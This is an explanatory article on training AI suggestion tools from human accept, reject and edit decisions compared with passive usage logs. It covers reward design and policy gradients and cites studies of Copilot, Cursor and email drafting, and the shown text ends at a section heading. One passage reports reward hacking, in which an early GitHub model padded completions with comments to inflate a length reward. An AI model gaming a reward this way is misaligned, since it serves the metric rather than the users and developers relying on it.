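# Human Review of AI Suggestions as Training Feedback, Compared with Passive Usage Data

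## From a reviewer's decision or a usage log to training data

Many AI systems make suggestions, and a person decides what to do with each one before it takes effect. For example, a coding assistant proposes the next lines of a program, an email tool drafts a reply, or a diagnostic system names a likely disease. Software can record the person's decision, and developers can use that record to train the next version of the model. They can also train on usage data that people generate without judging anything, such as what they clicked, how long they stayed and whether they came back the next day. Developers and researchers disagree about which kind of record is more useful for training, and some doubt that either is suitable.

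A *suggestion* is any output that a person can accept, change or refuse before it takes effect, and a *review action* is what the person does with it. The person can accept the suggestion unchanged, reject it, or edit it by keeping some of it and changing the rest. In an *override*, the person goes further, either taking over from the machine altogether or replacing its decision with their own, as a doctor does by entering a different diagnosis from the one on the screen. *Passive usage data* are records of behaviour, such as clicks, time spent, follow-up messages and return visits, that software collects without asking anyone for a judgment.

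### One email, five outcomes

Suppose a salesperson asks an AI tool to write an email pitching a new line of running shoes to a customer. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) describes how the software company Salesforce logs the use of such a tool. One table stores the request, another stores the model's draft, and others record what the user does next.

If the salesperson sends the draft as it is, the log gains an acceptance. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, also take an email assistant as their example, and write each entry as three items: the context, the model's response and the user's final version. When the last two are identical, they call it an "empty edit". (The stored draft is not always the text that was on the screen. An application may translate the model's text or split it up first,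 and Bhonsle notes that users then judge the altered version without knowing that the model wrote something else. Salesforce keeps a separate record for such versions.)

If the salesperson rewrites the greeting and cuts a paragraph, the log holds both versions, and a program can compute the *edit distance* between them, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) covers 108 cases in which an AI system drafted the closing report for a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Analysts usually either kept nearly all of the draft or dropped a substantial part of it. They kept at least 95% in 59 cases, less than 75% in 28, and an amount in between in 21.

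If the salesperson deletes the drafted email, the tool records a rejection. The log then holds the draft and the rejection, but not what was wrong with the draft. If the salesperson then writes a different email in the same window, the tool can store that too, and the entry becomes an override with the person's own text attached. If they write it in another program, the tool has only the deletion.

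An ignored draft is harder to label. In Salesforce's design, a draft can have any number of feedback entries, including none, so if the salesperson never returns to a draft, the request and the text are stored without feedback. Other systems infer the missing feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a code-completion plug-in that the RLinf team modified to send data to a training system. The plug-in reports an acceptance when the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection when the programmer makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. The training data can therefore show a rejection when the programmer had only stepped away from the keyboard.

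Last, the salesperson might type back, "No, I said the women's range, and make it shorter." They haven't pressed a feedback button, and the tool stores the message as another request, so a person or program has to identify it as a complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use a scheme from earlier work that sorts such messages into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. The salesperson's reply points out an error and explains how to fix it, so it contains more information than a thumbs-down would.

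A company can also collect a crude signal from users' messages without training on it. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported on code that the AI company Anthropic accidentally leaked in March 2026. Its coding assistant appears to use simple pattern matching to scan users' messages for profanity and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, called the result "a product health metric" that does not change how the model behaves.

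### Judgments and traces overlap

Researchers use an older pair of terms, *explicit feedback* and *implicit feedback*, for roughly this distinction. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) defines explicit feedback as an assessment that people give through an interface made for that purpose, knowing that the system will interpret it as an assessment. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from things people do for their own purposes, perhaps without knowing that anyone is using those actions as feedback.

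Writers disagree about whether accepting or rejecting a suggestion is explicit feedback. Boukhelifa and colleagues count accepting or rejecting search results as explicit. Bhonsle classes accepting, editing and regenerating an email as implicit, and reserves "explicit" for signals such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Both classifications are reasonable. A salesperson reviewing a draft does judge it, but in order to send an email, and may not be thinking about teaching the model. The term "review action" avoids this disagreement because it depends only on what the person did with a suggestion, not on whom they meant to inform.

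Review actions and passive usage data overlap. In GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that shows its suggestions inside the programmer's editor, pressing Tab inserts the suggested code. That keypress is a decision, and it is also recorded in Copilot's telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used this telemetry as it stood in August 2022. Each record held a time, an action, and some features of the suggestion and of the code around the cursor. The actions included "reject", but Copilot had no reject button, so pressing Escape or typing something different counted as a rejection.

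"Accept" was also an imprecise label, because programmers could accept a suggestion before judging it. Copilot showed its suggestions in a single colour, so programmers may press Tab just to read the code with proper highlighting, as Mozannar and colleagues point out. Others accept several single-line suggestions in a row and check them afterwards as a block.

*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of novice programmers using Copilot, found mismatches in both directions between accepting a suggestion and using it. Some novices typed out a suggestion by hand, often character for character, instead of pressing Tab, which counts as accepting it. Thirteen participants at least once accepted code and then deleted it moments later without having changed any of it.

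Passive usage data can also contain deliberate judgments. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people who use feeds such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty of them ignored or swiped past posts on purpose to tell the system what they did not want, and fourteen deliberately clicked on things to see more like them. The researchers call this "intentional implicit feedback". *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment with a custom music player, followed by a survey in which nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to steer recommendations. Some ignore content they like because they do not want to be swamped with it. A developer who treats every skip as dislike will wrongly conclude that these people dislike that content. Both studies concern entertainment, and people trying to finish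 a piece of work may have less patience for training their tools, but a click alone does not show whether the person was trying to steer the system.

### What a real log holds

*Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, which matched developers' survey answers to usage records from early 2022, lists the events that Copilot collected. A "completion" here is a piece of suggested code.

| Event | What it stands for |
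|---|---|
| opportunity | The editor and the plug-in estimate that a completion might be appropriate here (the cursor is not in the middle of a word, for example) |
| shown | A completion appears on the screen |
| accepted | The developer takes the completion into the file |
| accepted_char | The number of characters in the accepted completion |
| unchanged_X | The completion is still in the file, unmodified, after X seconds |
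| mostly_unchanged_X | The completion is still in the file after X seconds with limited changes, meaning an edit distance under 33% |
| active hour | An hour in which the developer used the editor with the plug-in running |

X is 30, 120, 300 or 600 seconds. The study used several values because it is not clear how long to wait before concluding that a piece of code has survived. After ten minutes, a change may have little to do with the suggestion, since the code is by then part of the program.

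Raw counts favour whoever works longest, so analysts divide one count by another. The *acceptance rate* is the share of completions shown that the developer accepts, which was 27% in this study. The *persistence rate* is the share of accepted completions that are still there after the set time. The two rates have different denominators. If Copilot shows 100 completions, the developer accepts 27, and 18 of those are untouched after 30 seconds, the acceptance rate is 27% and the 30-second persistence rate is 18 out of 27, or about 67%. A tool that suggested very little, and only when the next line was obvious, could score well on both rates and still be of little use. The study therefore also measured how many of the moments when a completion might have helped ended in one that the developer accepted and left unchanged.

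The log contains both review decisions and passive usage data. "Accepted" is a review decision. "Unchanged after 600 seconds" is passive because the software checked whether the code was still there without asking the developer whether it was still good. None of the listed events records whether the code worked.

That study used the events to measure the tool, but they can also be used to train it. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from people on Copilot's individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. The data it may use include outputs that the user accepted or modified, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, file names and navigation patterns, so a single programme now draws on review actions, ratings and passive usage data.

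### From the log to an update

For training purposes, a language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to change those probabilities. Misra and colleagues observe that a log of user edits can provide data for all three of the usual training methods.

- *Supervised fine-tuning* makes the model more likely to produce given example outputs, here the email as the salesperson finally sent it.
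- *Preference learning* uses pairs of outputs of which one is known to be preferred, and makes the model favour the edited email over its own first draft.
- *Reinforcement learning* gives each output a number, the *reward*, and trains the model to raise it; a draft might score higher the fewer changes the salesperson had to make.

The edited email suits every training method, but the other outcomes suit only some. An email sent unchanged is a good example to imitate and earns a high reward, but there is no second text to pair it with. A deleted draft earns a low reward and gives the model nothing to imitate. The annoyed follow-up can provide more training data if the tool gets another try. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models on simulated shoppers' reactions. When a judging program classified a reaction as a "no", the model tried again, and a successful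 second attempt became both an example to imitate and the preferred answer in a preference pair.

Companies already run the reward method on live users. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Tab on which suggestions people accept or reject in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report turning users' responses to Composer, the company's coding agent, into rewards and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. They compare versions partly by two passive measures: whether the agent's edits stay in the code, and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

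In each case, someone had to write a rule for how the log would be used to update the model, such as whether silence counts as a rejection or "fine, next" counts as praise. Much of the argument over these signals is about such rules.

### Where people disagree

Some researchers would build training data from review actions. A person who accepts, rejects or rewrites a suggestion is responding to that particular output, usually because they need the result. Misra and colleagues trust edits because people fixing an email they have to send will probably fix it properly.

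Others prefer passive usage data, largely because collecting it requires no extra effort from the user. Asking for feedback can be disruptive, as Liu and colleagues say in explaining why they study chat logs, and only a small share of people volunteer it. Usage data can also capture what people do after they accept a suggestion. If a developer accepts some code and deletes it five minutes later, the deletion is probably better evidence than the acceptance.

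Others distrust both, because people approve things they have not read and thank assistants that have failed them. Kongsilp writes that "a reaction carries no information the user did not have." A customer who cannot see whether a refund went through can be sincerely pleased with an agent that never issued it, and even a careful reading of the customer's message will not reveal that the refund is missing.

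Part of this dispute is about how closely an acceptance, an edit or a surviving line of code tracks whether the suggestion was good. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a line of code and a medical diagnosis. It also depends on whether people check suggestions before approving them, and an approval can look the same in the log either way.

The remaining disagreement is about how training on the signal changes it. A usage log records how people reacted to one version of a model. Once developers train on that log, the next log records reactions to a new version, trained towards whatever people approved of last time. An acceptance rate that tracked quality quite well before anyone optimised for it may then track something else.

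## The case for accept and reject decisions as a training signal

One argument for training on accept and reject decisions is that each one judges a particular output. The log can also include the code around the cursor, so the model's developer knows the context in which the programmer made the decision. Programmers have a reason to decide carefully, because an accepted line goes into their own program and they will have to fix it if it is wrong. The decision takes one keystroke, which they would press anyway to get the code. Jackson and colleagues contrast Cursor's use of these decisions with the usual practice of training on fixed datasets or paying people to label outputs. RLinf's engineers add that an accept or reject can serve directly as the reward, so nobody has to train a second model to imitate human preferences.

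Rejections are useful for training because most other data contain few clear examples of what not to do. GitHub's engineers had this problem with next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes the programmer's next change. They found that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model what a good edit looks like but cannot explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a related problem with a version that proposes edits far from the cursor. The first training set had too few examples of the programmer staying on the same line, so the model jumped around the file too readily. The team had to add such examples, including some in which the programmer was halfway through typing a name. A log of review decisions already contains thousands of examples of unwelcome suggestions.

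### The reward for Cursor Tab

In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trained Tab, its code suggestion model. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and often nobody could predict from the code so far what the programmer will do next. Even a perfect model should show nothing then. Cursor therefore needed a reward that would teach the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest.

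If they had rewarded acceptances and ignored rejections, the model could never have lost by making a suggestion, and training would have pushed it to suggest something at every keystroke. So they charge for rejections. In their worked example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

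0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive exactly when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. Suppose the model has 100 possible suggestions, each with a 10% chance of acceptance. Showing them all gives an expected total reward of 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25, or −15, so showing none is better. At a 40% chance of acceptance, the total is +15. A developer can set any threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an accept and −t for a reject, which makes the expected reward p − t.

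The model is not given p, the chance of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues presume that it learns an internal estimate of p, or at least of whether p exceeds the threshold, because earning a high reward requires one. Their production reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

### From the reward to an update

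A reward only scores what the model did. To improve the model, a developer has to know how to change θ, the long list of internal numbers that determines its behaviour. *Policy gradient* methods supply that. Write s for the state of the programmer's code, a for the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes that action, R(s, a) for the reward, and J for the average reward. The policy gradient theorem, in the simple form that applies when each suggestion earns its own reward, is

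∇J = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here ∇ is the direction of change in θ that increases this quantity fastest, and E is an average over situations and the actions the model takes in them. For each logged suggestion, the training program computes the change to θ that would have made the suggestion more likely and multiplies it by the reward. An accept moves θ in that direction, and a reject moves it a third as far in the opposite direction, so three rejections cancel one acceptance of the same suggestion, which matches the 25% threshold. Making no suggestion has zero reward, so it doesn't change θ directly, but it becomes more likely when rejected suggestions become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one.

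The derivation of the gradient shows why the data must be *on-policy*, meaning that they must come from the version of the model in training. In a given situation, the average reward is the sum of π(a | s) R(s, a) over all possible actions. The programmer's reaction to a given suggestion does not depend on θ, so the gradient is the sum of R(s, a) ∇π(a | s). Since ∇π equals π ∇ log π, this is the sum of π(a | s) R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s), which is the average of R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) over what the model itself produces. Cursor can therefore estimate the gradient from recorded suggestions.

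However, the weights apply only to the current model. After one update, the old log contains too many of the suggestions that the new model makes less often, and few or no reactions to the ones it makes more often. Jackson and colleagues therefore have to release each new version to users and collect new decisions before the next update. When they wrote, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and they hoped to shorten it.

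Live use also limits the choice of training algorithm. Some popular algorithms compare several of the model's answers to the same request, but a programmer sees one suggestion and gives one verdict. When RLinf's engineers rebuilt Cursor's method with open-source software, they used an algorithm that works from single rewards and caps the size of each update, because single verdicts give noisy estimates. They did not yet have enough real users to test it, so an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model about twenty times its size. The software evidently works, but the gain did not come from people's accept and reject decisions.

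### Fewer suggestions, and about as many acceptances

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and both models faced the same stream of requests, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new model would show 79 and programmers would again accept about 30, so the number of rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

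GitHub's figures for its next edit suggestions in 2025 allow the same calculation. Each row compares a new model with the one it replaced.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions, new ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | 1.01 |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | 1.30 |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 1.00 |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | 0.96 |

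The May and November releases look much like Cursor's, but GitHub's engineers describe a different kind of training. They added examples in which the right action was no edit, adjusted the thresholds for showing a suggestion, and used a large reasoning model to grade edits during reinforcement learning. It seems that a tool that shows fewer suggestions gets a higher acceptance rate, however its makers achieve this. Cursor's result still supports using review decisions, because it suggests that a model can learn from them when to show nothing, without a grader or hand-picked examples. No single threshold will suit all of GitHub's users, since some complained that the tool was too eager while others wanted it to jump in immediately and continuously.

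### Predicting the decision and hiding weak suggestions

Cursor trained the Tab model itself because it wanted to use what the model had already learned about code and to stop the model from producing bad suggestions. Jackson and colleagues thought it would also have been viable to train a second, much smaller model to predict whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, and to hide any suggestion with a poor score. They cite Parth Thakkar's discovery that Copilot did something similar in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

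Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out where such a threshold ought to lie. Showing a suggestion costs the programmer the time to check it, plus any time spent waiting for it. An acceptance saves the difference between writing the code after a rejection and tidying up the suggestion after accepting it. Provided that difference is positive, the tool should hide a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below

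(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting takes none, writing takes 20 and editing takes 8, the threshold is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. A longer, more intricate suggestion takes more time to check but may also save more, so the right threshold varies by suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues could not calculate it in practice because their best attempt to predict checking time explained only 13% of the variation. They instead predicted acceptance and set a fixed cut-off.

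Mozannar and colleagues used two weeks of Copilot data, covering 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python, to train two models that decide which suggestions to hide. The first uses only the code and the recent session, and can withhold a suggestion before Copilot generates it. When the first model's prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and the second model uses that as well. On logs held back from training, the pair could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions shown, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. If suggestions had been hidden at random, the figure would have been 77.5%, the rejection rate across the test data. The pair would also have hidden about 6% of the suggestions that programmers accepted. GitHub has since built a minimal version of the method into Copilot, but the test was retrospective, and Mozannar and colleagues say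 that only a study with users could establish whether hiding suggestions makes programmers more productive.

They also found that the decision depends on more than the suggestion. For a smaller set of 1,096 suggestions, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, such as thinking about the code or looking something up. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time without those labels and 84% of the time with them. A rejection may therefore mean that the programmer was busy, which the log doesn't record.

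de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested the idea on live users of the programming tools that JetBrains makes. They gave some users a filter that hid suggestions it expected them to turn down, and compared them with users who had no filter. The acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though the groups were small (62 to 151 people each) and those falls could be chance. A companion model, which decides whether to request a completion at all, went to a much larger group. There the acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, a small drop but a statistically significant one. So a tool can look better by its acceptance rate while contributing slightly less of the program.

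Filters also bias the data used to train later filters. Programmers can't accept or reject a suggestion that the tool has hidden, so the recorded decisions cover only suggestions that the old filter approved. To collect unbiased examples, the JetBrains team had to switch existing filters off, but this annoyed users, so the team could do it only on a limited scale.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses typing speed, pauses and similar behaviour, but no code. It blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. But even if every blocked request would have led to a rejection, and programmers had otherwise behaved as before, the rate would have reached only about 28%. Something else must have changed between the two periods. Perhaps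 people were more receptive when the tool interrupted them less, or perhaps the nine regular users had got used to it.

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the model with the highest reported accuracy, which predicted developers' decisions correctly 97.3% of the time. They used about 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company. Developers rejected about nine in ten suggestions in the test data, so a program that always predicted rejection would have scored around 90%. The model's performance on accepted suggestions is a fairer measure. It identified 86% of them, and 86% of the acceptances it predicted were correct. The model relied most on the editor version, which was a proxy for the version of the underlying AI model, and on how often the developer had accepted suggestions before.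 The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code did not reliably separate accepted suggestions from rejected ones. Because the model relies heavily on a developer's history, using it to filter suggestions may hide good ones from developers who have rejected many.

### When a rejection is only silence

All of these methods need negative examples, most of which come from people who took no particular action on the suggestion. The rules for recognising a rejection vary.

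| Data | What counts as a rejection |
|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | The programmer carries on typing |
| RLinf | The programmer makes another edit, or ten seconds pass without a Tab |
| Al Awad and colleagues | The programmer asks for another suggestion, or does nothing for 30 seconds |
| de Moor and colleagues | The programmer presses Escape or ignores the suggestion |

GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot defines rejection in two ways. For code, it lists dismissing a suggestion and ignoring it by continuing to type as separate choices, but for the text that describes a proposed change, it counts continuing to type as rejecting the suggestion.

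Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to teach the model. Silence is a reasonable negative label for teaching it when to show a suggestion, because the programmer did not want the suggestion at that moment, even if the code was correct. But the same label can be wrong when the model is learning what code to write. For example, when novices copy out Copilot's suggestions by hand, the first rule in the table counts each copy as a rejection.

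A tool can distinguish rejected suggestions from ignored ones. Microsoft's interface for suggestions in its VS Code editor classifies each one as explicitly accepted, explicitly rejected or "ignored", and flags whether the user's typing disagreed with an ignored suggestion. de Moor and colleagues count every ignored suggestion as a negative when they train their filters, but they separately tally explicit cancellations (Escape, a mouse click or a cursor movement), which they consider a likelier sign of frustration. Cursor's reward discourages showing any suggestion that the user does not accept, so it appears to penalize the model equally whether the user deliberately refused the suggestion or was looking elsewhere.

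### Acceptance rewards short suggestions

A reward based on acceptance has a more serious flaw when it is used to choose which suggestion to show, because it can favor a short suggestion over a more useful long one. Suppose a model can write five lines, each with an independent 80% chance of being what the programmer wants, and the programmer accepts only if everything shown is right. The first line alone has an 80% chance of acceptance, while all five together have about a 33% chance. Under the simple version of Cursor's reward, the single line gets 0.55 on average and the full answer gets 0.08, although the full answer would save far more typing. Cursor's production reward takes the size of the suggestion into account, which should reduce the problem.

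Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 Python problems that have known solutions. They cut each solution off at every possible point, which produced candidates ranging from the first fragment to the full solution, and had a model trained on programmers' acceptances pick the best. Since every candidate came from a correct solution, a good model should have picked the complete one. Given only the problem description, the model chose almost evenly across all lengths. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, its choice fell within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems, and in at least 40 it was the very first fragment, which may be no more than a word such as "return". The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may already have been short, so the experiment cannot prove that the reward alone causes the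 bias.

GitHub's experience suggests that the bias is real. *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which users also reported. The company now also tracks *accepted and retained characters*, the amount of suggested text that programmers accept and keep. A one-word suggestion adds little to that total, and so does a long one that the programmer accepts but soon deletes. GitHub's new custom model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded with 35% less delay, so better code may not account for the whole improvement.

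Rewarding length can go wrong too. An early version of that model learned to write longer completions by padding them with comments. This is an example of *reward hacking*, or raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. GitHub's engineers added penalties for unnecessary comments. Before trying a model on users, they also run its completed code against tests and have another language model score the code's quality.

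In a live test, the long-distance feature that Duvvur and colleagues built raised the amount of code that programmers wrote through next edit suggestions by 23%, but programmers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. A rejection showed that the model had chosen the wrong place or the wrong moment for a jump, but the engineers had to look at what the programmer did afterwards to find the right one. They added a stage of reinforcement learning with a reward based on how closely the predicted location matched where the programmer's cursor went next. Rejections then fell, and the amount of code written through the feature rose again.

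## The case for edits and overrides as a training signal

Unlike a rejection, an edit shows where the fault was and what the user wanted instead. Suppose the salesperson's tool drafts the sentence

> Our new running shoes will arrive in stores soon.

and the salesperson changes it to

> Our new women's running shoes will arrive in stores on Friday.

The salesperson kept eight of the nine original words, so the problem must have been a missing word and a vague date.

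This edit provides three training signals: an example to imitate, a preference pair and an edit distance. The distance is three words (inserting "women's", replacing "soon" with "on" and inserting "Friday"), or 0.33 per word of the draft. It is a crude signal because it ignores what the words mean. If the tool had written "on Monday" and the salesperson had corrected it to "on Friday", the distance would have been only one word, even though the mistake would have sent customers to the shop on the wrong day.

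### An objective for each signal

Misra and colleagues write down a training objective for each signal. Let x be the request and its context, y the model's draft, y′ the user's final text, and π(y | x) the probability that the model in training writes y. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the final texts, so it maximises the average over the log of

log π(y′ | x)

For preference learning they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. It maximises the average of

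log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) ÷ π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)] )

Here π_ref is the old model that wrote the drafts, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close training keeps the new model to the old one. The new model does well on this objective if it raises the probability of the edited text by a larger factor than that of the draft.

To learn from cost, a developer first trains a second model, f, to predict the edit distance from the request and the draft. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to minimise the average, over the drafts it writes, of

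f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)]

The second term penalises drafts the old model would rarely have written. Since f may be very inaccurate for unfamiliar drafts, the analysis replaces it with a pessimistic version, the highest cost consistent with the log. That version is usually impractical to compute.

The analysis depends on an assumption about users. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns y into y′, and let π* be the ideal policy, which keeps edit costs low without straying too far from the old model. Misra and colleagues assume that

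q(y′ | x, y) ÷ q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) ÷ π*(y | x)

Misra and colleagues assume that if the ideal policy is four times as likely to write text B as text A, users are four times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. Users can make a text worse, but more often make it better. A second assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ of reaching the best response in one edit.

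γ limits what imitation can achieve. Even with unlimited data, a model that imitates edited texts learns only to write what users produce after one round of editing. Misra and colleagues prove that one round multiplies the gap between the old model and the ideal policy by at most 1 − γ. Suppose the gap starts at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). If γ is 0.9, editing reduces the gap to 0.05 or less, but if γ is 0.1, the gap may still be 0.45.

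Preference learning does not have this limit, because it only requires knowing which of two texts is better and can continue in the same direction past the user's version. However, the logged pairs must resemble texts the new model might write. Learning from cost is the most efficient method when the other two are at a disadvantage, the cost is easy to predict, and the old model already writes good drafts fairly often.

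### A test with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on two tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). The tool has to summarise a document or write an email for a user whose preferences depend on the kind of document. For a Wikipedia page, for example, the user wants a brief summary in bullet points with parallel structure. The tool has no access to the preferences or to the label for the kind of document.

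The "user" in these tests was a language model whose instructions listed the preferences. A thorough editor corrected each draft to satisfy all the preferences, while a partial editor used only a random selection of them. Each kind of editor revised 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails drafted by a small model. After training, each new model wrote 200 texts per task for a thorough editor, regardless of which kind had supplied its training data. The table gives the average edit cost, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

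| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor | Largest gap from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both in one objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
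| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Imitating thorough editors reduced the measured editing that summaries needed from 0.95 to 0.54, but imitating partial editors hardly helped. A partial editor's final text satisfies only some of the preferences, so the model learned to write half-corrected summaries, and the thorough editor in the test had to correct the rest. Preference learning did better with the partial editors' summaries because a half-corrected summary is still better than the draft. With the thorough editors' summaries, however, it did worse than no training. The models trained on preference pairs also tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, which suggests that the training was unstable. Misra and colleagues removed the repetition before scoring.

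They combined the signals in two ways. The first added the imitation and preference objectives and trained a single model on the sum. The second trained separate models and had a program choose one for each request, usually the one that had needed the least editing so far, while sometimes trying the others. Imitation and preference learning failed in different places, so both combinations avoided the worst failures of each. The difference between the combinations in the last column (0.161 against 0.159) is well within the variation between runs. The single combined model was best for summaries, but for emails with partial editors it barely improved on no training, and preference learning alone did much better.

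These tests used a simulated editor instead of people. It had exactly defined preferences, no fatigue or boredom, and no private information about the subject. The results apply to human users only if those users edit in a similar way. Misra and colleagues also did not test the cost objective because it was too hard to implement, so the argument for it is theoretical.

### Learning from small improvements

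In 2012, Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed *coactive learning*, which requires only that a user's version be better than the machine's. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, adapted the idea to language models. They rate an edit by α, the fraction of the possible improvement that it achieves. If the draft is worth 4 points to the user, the best possible text 10 and the edited text 5.5, then α is 1.5 ÷ 6, or 0.25. Writing R for the value of a text, they assume that

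R(edited) − R(draft) ≥ α [R(best) − R(draft)] − ξ

where ξ allows for edits that achieve less than this or make the text worse.

Nobody can observe these values, but the inequality still shows that the model can learn. If ξ is zero, the draft falls short of the best text by at most 1/α times the user's improvement. The model offered its draft because it rated that draft at least as highly as the user's version, so each improvement also reveals a mistake in the model's ratings. As the model makes fewer mistakes, its drafts must get closer to the best text. With an α of 0.25, the guarantee is four times weaker than with perfect edits, so small improvements slow learning without preventing it. Frequent harmful edits are a bigger problem, because the error they cause does not shrink as the model learns.

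In standard preference learning, a person chooses between two texts from the same model, whereas an editor can introduce text the model would never have proposed. Tucker and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback by using GPT-4 to judge each trained model against the original. On summaries, the model trained on improvements won 67% of its comparisons with the original, and the model trained on choices won 56%. On general requests for help, the figures were 59% and 54%. In a smaller experiment, a model kept learning even when about 40% of the preference pairs had the worse text marked as better.

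These users were simulated too. In the comparison with GPT-4 as judge, the "improvement" was a new answer from an expert model that scored higher than the draft, not an edit of the draft. Tucker and colleagues also tried rewriting just the last few words of each draft, which is closer to how people edit, and the model learned from that as well.

### Describing a user's preferences in words

Training a separate model for each user would be expensive, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could also invalidate the results of safety tests done before release. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the model unchanged. After each substantial edit, it prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, and stores the description with the context. For a new request, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier contexts, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The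 user can read and correct this description, which they couldn't do with a change to the model's weights.

GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 requests per task. CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a tool that learned nothing. Two simpler methods inferred a single preference for all documents, and both did worse on summaries than the tool that learned nothing, probably because the user wanted different styles for different kinds of document. In a follow-up, three people edited summaries to fit a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a tool that had been told the preference.

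### Training on the code that programmers keep

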